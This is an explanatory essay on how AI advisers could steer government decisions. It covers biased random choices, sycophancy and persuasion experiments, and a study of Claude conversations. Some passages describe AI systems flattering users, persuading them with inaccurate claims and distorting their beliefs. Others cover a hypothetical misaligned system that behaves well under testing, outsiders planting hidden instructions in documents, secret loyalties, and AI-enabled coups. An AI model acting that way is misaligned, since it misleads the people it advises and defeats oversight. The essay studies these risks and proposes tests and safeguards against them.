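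The operator's influence can be hard to notice. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment with two versions of a chatbot that differed only in their hidden instructions. One version had an extra line encouraging it to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning". A minister whose office supplied the chatbot would not normally see such a line.

### Asking a model to toss a coin

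A leader who can't decide between two equally good options might ask a chatbot to pick one at random. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested how well models do this. They made each request 200 times to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. When they asked for a coin toss, it returned heads 85% of the time. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78% of its answers, and when they ruled out 42, it returned 37 about half the time.

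They repeated the tests on five other models. Judging by their figures for a fair coin, Gemini 3 Flash gave its more common side about 56% of the time, GPT-5.4 about 70%, Llama 3.3 about 77% and DeepSeek V3.2 about 96%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same side every time. Models released since then may do better.

GPT-4o did no better with unequal odds. When asked for A 70% of the time and B 30%, it returned A every time. A Naskapi party that asked it to follow the best mixed strategy in the two-ground game would probably go to the poorer ground every day, and a herd that had adapted could safely stay at the richer one.

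The model did produce the right proportions of heads and tails when Jang and colleagues asked for 20 tosses at once. But it gave nearly the same list each time, mostly alternating between the two, so an opponent with the same model could predict the next toss.

Part of the problem seems to come from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. OLMo-2's developers released a copy of the model from each stage of training, and its average error rose from 0.24 before that training to 0.44 at the end, where 0 means the answers match the requested odds perfectly. The prompt's language can matter too. According to *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), several models simulated coin tosses that were nearly fair in one language and very unfair in another, though most models did well at making up random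 four-digit PINs.

A chatbot that can run programs can avoid all this by calling a random-number generator. Choices that a model makes unprompted and describes as arbitrary are harder to deal with. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) reports on answers that 12 models explained as guesses, coin flips or the like. On a set of questions about social stereotypes, the share of these answers that were not random ranged from 59% to 82%, compared with about 50% for real guessing, and the answers leaned towards particular groups. On another set, five models' "guesses" depended on the order of the options, so whoever writes the list has some control over the answer.

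### Two thousand close decisions

Suppose a government awards 2,000 small grants a year, each time choosing between a city project and an equally good rural one. If officials toss a fair coin each time, about 1,000 grants go to each kind of project, with a standard deviation of about 22. If they all follow one model that recommends the city project 60% of the time, about 1,200 grants go to city projects and 800 to rural ones.

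Either choice would have been reasonable in each case, so no single decision looks wrong and a check on accuracy would find nothing. A reviewer who read 20 decisions would find about 12 city grants, but a fair coin gives at least 12 heads in 20 tosses about a quarter of the time. The reviewer would need about 200 comparable decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting a tilt of this size at the usual 5% significance threshold. Once someone has collected all 2,000 decisions, the tilt is obvious, because 1,200 city grants is about nine standard deviations above the 1,000 expected from an even split.

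The 60% figure is invented. The coin experiments show that models can favour one answer when there is no reason to prefer either, but not which answer they would favour for real grants, or how strongly.

Officials have biases too, so a fair coin may be the wrong comparison. If 100 officials make 20 decisions each, and half favour cities as strongly as the other half favour villages, the totals come out about even. If most of them grew up in the capital, the totals may favour cities. A widely used model is unusual because the same bias can affect every office at once.

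### Whether another model gives a second opinion

If different offices used different models, the models' tilts would partly cancel out, but only to the extent that they leaned in different directions. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models the same 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They used software to represent the meaning of each answer as a list of numbers, then compared the lists. Different models' answers to the same request had an average similarity of 71% to 82%, while random pairs of answers to different requests scored between 10% and 20%.

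Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that answers to the same request will look similar by this measure even if they express different ideas. They found that such pairs typically scored about 70%, near the bottom of the range Jiang and colleagues reported between models. This does not explain the whole effect, because the original pairs scored above 80% two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. But there is no comparison with people, who might also give similar answers.

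The best-known example in the dispute is a request for a metaphor about time. Schaeffer and colleagues got 750 answers from 15 newer models, and about 80% compared time to a river. However, the answers about time were among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and they could increase the variety by changing the prompt.

Similar metaphors don't prove that models share a bias on grants. If they do, asking for a second opinion can increase the bias. Suppose two models each favour a city project over a village one 60% of the time, independently of each other, and officials act only when both agree, asking both again when they differ. The models agree on the city with probability 0.36 and on the village with probability 0.16, so 69% of the grants go to cities, compared with 60% if the officials had followed one model.

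### Agreement with the person who asks

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user, reinforces the user's leaning instead of adding one from the model. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In 2,000 posts from an online forum where members had voted that the poster was in the wrong, the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

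They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either tended to take their side or did not. After eight rounds, those with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again.

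In another of the experiments, it made no detectable difference whether people thought the advice came from a machine or a person. But sycophantic advice had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. This fits Boyer's idea that people trust a verdict more when it seems separate from anyone's interests, although here the seemingly detached adviser was repeating the listener's own view. The researchers measured perceived objectivity rather than assigning it at random, so people may also have called the adviser objective because they liked the answer.

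Warning people doesn't seem to help much. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a chatbot about their own conflicts. A label saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong made them trust it less, but did not reliably reduce its effect on how right they felt.

Companies could train models to disagree more, but users may like them less. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found that an ordinary version of a chatbot agreed with users' stated views 72% of the time and a more objective version 55%. Users found the objective version less satisfying and trusted it less. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) found that most people who had a choice picked a sycophantic chatbot over more balanced ones,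 because it was easy to talk to and they felt understood. A king who preferred flattering diviners would have discouraged disagreement at his court in much the same way.

A perfectly sycophantic adviser would leave a leader in charge of his decisions but badly informed. It would also pass on the influence of whoever had spoken to him first. Suppose an aide has made a minister 60% confident that a plan is sound. He asks a chatbot, and it approves. If he thinks it approves 90% of sound plans and 20% of unsound ones, he should be 87% confident. But if it approves 70% of the unsound plans that he seems to like, its approval mostly reflects the opinion he got from the aide, and he should be only 66% confident.

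All of these experiments involve ordinary users with everyday problems. A leader has more experience of flattery than most people and has staff who can contradict him, but he is also more able to avoid them.

### Persuasion

A model can also move people away from what they already think. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. People rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement about British policy, talked to a persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The table shows the average shift compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated.

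| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | About 13 to 14 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for a £1,000 prize. For the coaching, they practised against the AI system that had beaten them. They drew level only when the researchers slowed it down and cut its messages from nearly 300 words to about 50. The AI systems' advantage therefore seems to come mainly from how much information they can supply.

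Accurate and inaccurate claims in that information were about equally associated with persuasion, and people could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading matters less if the decision comes soon after the conversation. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity straight after a chat. An AI system raised donations by 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat, while professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

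The researchers had instructed these systems to persuade. An adviser without such instructions may not try to, and a leader asking for a summary is in a different position from a participant whose partner is arguing for a view. The experiments show what an operator could achieve by instructing a model to change its user's mind.

### Real conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied how often people hand over their judgement to AI in ordinary use. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The team used a Claude model to rate 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for their potential to give people false beliefs, replace their values or take over decisions that depended on those values.

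Severe risks were rare. The most common, a risk of distorting the user's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would still be about 76,000 a day if there were a hundred million conversations daily. Milder risks appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but less than 1% of those on software.

Users' beliefs usually became distorted because Claude had agreed with them, not because it had invented something. Some users addressed it as an expert or a master and asked its permission for everyday decisions. A few conversations were literal divination, in which users accepted tarot readings and astrology from Claude as guidance on how to live.

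Users also rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk more positively than other conversations. Companies use such ratings in training, so the ratings could reinforce the behaviour. This is the sort of feedback Elster asked for, and it resembles how Ndembu clients may have rewarded diviners who detected what the clients already believed.

The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, since a single conversation rarely shows what the user did afterwards. In 0.018% of conversations, they found signs that users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it. The study covers one company's consumer service and doesn't identify any leaders or officials.

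### How influence could grow without accuracy

So far, this is evidence that advisers have tendencies and that people respond to them. For an adviser to gain lasting influence over a government, people would also have to defer to it for reasons unrelated to how good its advice is. The four functions suggest how that might happen.

An AI adviser's influence could begin with ties. An official who has no preference between two options loses nothing by letting a model choose, and he avoids an argument, even if he doesn't think the model knows better. But if every office does this, the model's bias settles all 2,000 close decisions. And when several ministries coordinate by following one answer, a small change in that answer changes what they all do at once.

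Protection from blame could make officials check advice less. Suppose a model is wrong one time in ten, and an official can catch every mistake by checking, which takes effort he considers as bad as losing 0.3 units of standing. If he would lose 5 units for a mistake, checking saves him 0.5 units on average, so he checks. If following the model reduces that loss to 2 units, checking saves only 0.2, so he stops, even though the model hasn't improved. Mistakes and biases he would have caught now get through.

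Legitimacy could make the model harder to overrule. Suppose a leader who rejects a published recommendation faces awkward questions, and avoiding them is worth 3 units to him. He will then follow the recommendation whenever he prefers the other option by less than 3 units, so the model's advice determines the outcome in mild disagreements as well as ties. If this raises the number of decisions determined by its advice from 2,000 to 6,000, the same 60% tilt moves 600 decisions away from an even split instead of 200.

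The argument gets weaker with each step. Experiments support the claim that models have tendencies of their own, but not the claim that officials let those tendencies settle ties. The evidence on blame is mixed, since a machine's advice affected how much blame radiologists received but hardly changed the blame judges received. On legitimacy, President Lee's opponents easily rejected the answer he published. A model that no longer protected officials from blame or persuaded anybody would lose this extra influence.

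### Who could gain

| Who | How they could steer | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The leader | Ask privately until an answer suits him, then publish it | Lee published a favourable answer, but nobody has shown that he asked repeatedly |
| Staff who write prompts | Set a low bar or leave out an option | Fox's prompt in the US grants case |
| The company | Choose the training, the default instructions and what the model refuses | Experiments show that training and instructions change answers, but they did not involve governments |
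| An outsider | Hide instructions in a document the model will read, or plant misleading text online | A scenario for leaders' advisers |
| A misaligned system | Mislead people in pursuit of an aim its makers did not intend | A scenario for leaders' advisers |

The company is in an unusual position because it could influence both sides of a dispute. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone has equal access to the most persuasive models, suppliers could tilt the outcome by deciding which positions the models will argue for. A diviner who served two rival kings could also have influenced both sides, but he couldn't have advised every party in a parliament at the same time.

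To steer a leader through a model, an outsider would need the leader to rely on the model but wouldn't have to control it. Whoever invented the report about Mars in 7 BCE didn't control the Han astrologers' rules and only needed to know how the emperor would interpret such a sign.

A misaligned system would differ from the others because no person would have chosen its aim. It might also behave well whenever someone seemed to be testing it. A tilt towards city grants is not evidence of such an aim, since ordinary training can produce tilts that serve nobody. Consistent omissions that favoured the system's continued use would be more worrying, but a company that wanted more customers might produce the same pattern.

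### Larger scenarios

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that people could lose control of society without any AI system plotting against them. As Sharma and colleagues summarize the argument, AI systems gradually outcompete people for important roles in areas such as the economy and culture. Because those institutions then depend less on people, people are less able to keep them in line with human values. Sharma and colleagues add that this could start earlier, when people working with AI assistants outcompete people working alone. These teams could win because they are faster, even if the people in them accept decisions that don't reflect their own values.

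In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, the public can gradually lose influence over what government offices do together, even if the model's advice is good and each office does better by using it. But competition among offices doesn't by itself remove people's power to change the rules, since voters can still dismiss a government and a government can stop using a model. The scenario becomes serious if those controls weaken too, for example because officials no longer understand the work well enough to do it themselves again. The conversations with Claude don't show this happening.

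*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about a small group deliberately seizing power. In the past, such a group has needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to cooperate. AI systems that do the work of these people and obey one leader would remove this obstacle. The paper also discusses systems with secret loyalties, which would appear to serve a government but actually serve whoever had tampered with them.

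Two thousand of Xenophon's soldiers walked out of the camp, which an army of obedient machines could not be relied on to do. But a chatbot that only gives advice doesn't replace any soldiers, so most of this coup scenario depends on systems that act. Only a secret loyalty would be directly relevant to an adviser. A group planning a coup would also have to worry about rival companies, other governments and engineers who might notice the tampering. These obstacles may not be enough to prevent a coup, but they mean it would depend on much more than a leader's habit of consulting a model.

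### How leaders could stay in charge

A leader with accurate advice may be harder to steer than one without it. If a question has a checkable answer, such as whether a law puts an agency under the president, good advisers will all give it, whoever trained them. An aide who misdescribed the law would also be more likely to be caught. Steering would then be limited mainly to close decisions, choices about values, and which options to mention.

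Leaders have never had neutral human advisers either. A courtier has friends and ambitions, and he would notice if someone asked him the same question 200 times in a morning. Officials can test a model this way before they rely on it. They could give it pairs of cases that differ only in that the city and the village are swapped, and count how often the answer changes. Such a test would easily find a 60% tilt, but it might miss a secret loyalty that affected only a few important questions.

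Publishing prompts would help reveal what staff had asked for, as Fox's did once it came out in court. Publishing the operator's hidden instructions would reveal a line like the one in the sycophancy experiment. It wouldn't reveal tendencies that come from training, so the tests are needed as well.

Rival models can also help if people use them to find disagreements and not just to collect approval. A leader could also copy President Lee's opponents and ask a different question, such as what the best case against a plan is, without revealing that the plan is his. Kristersson's question about whether to "think the complete opposite" is a reasonable start.

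When a decision really is evenly balanced, officials could simply toss a coin in front of witnesses instead of asking the model. This would remove the model's tilt without making any decision worse, since by definition no adviser can improve on a coin toss in such cases.
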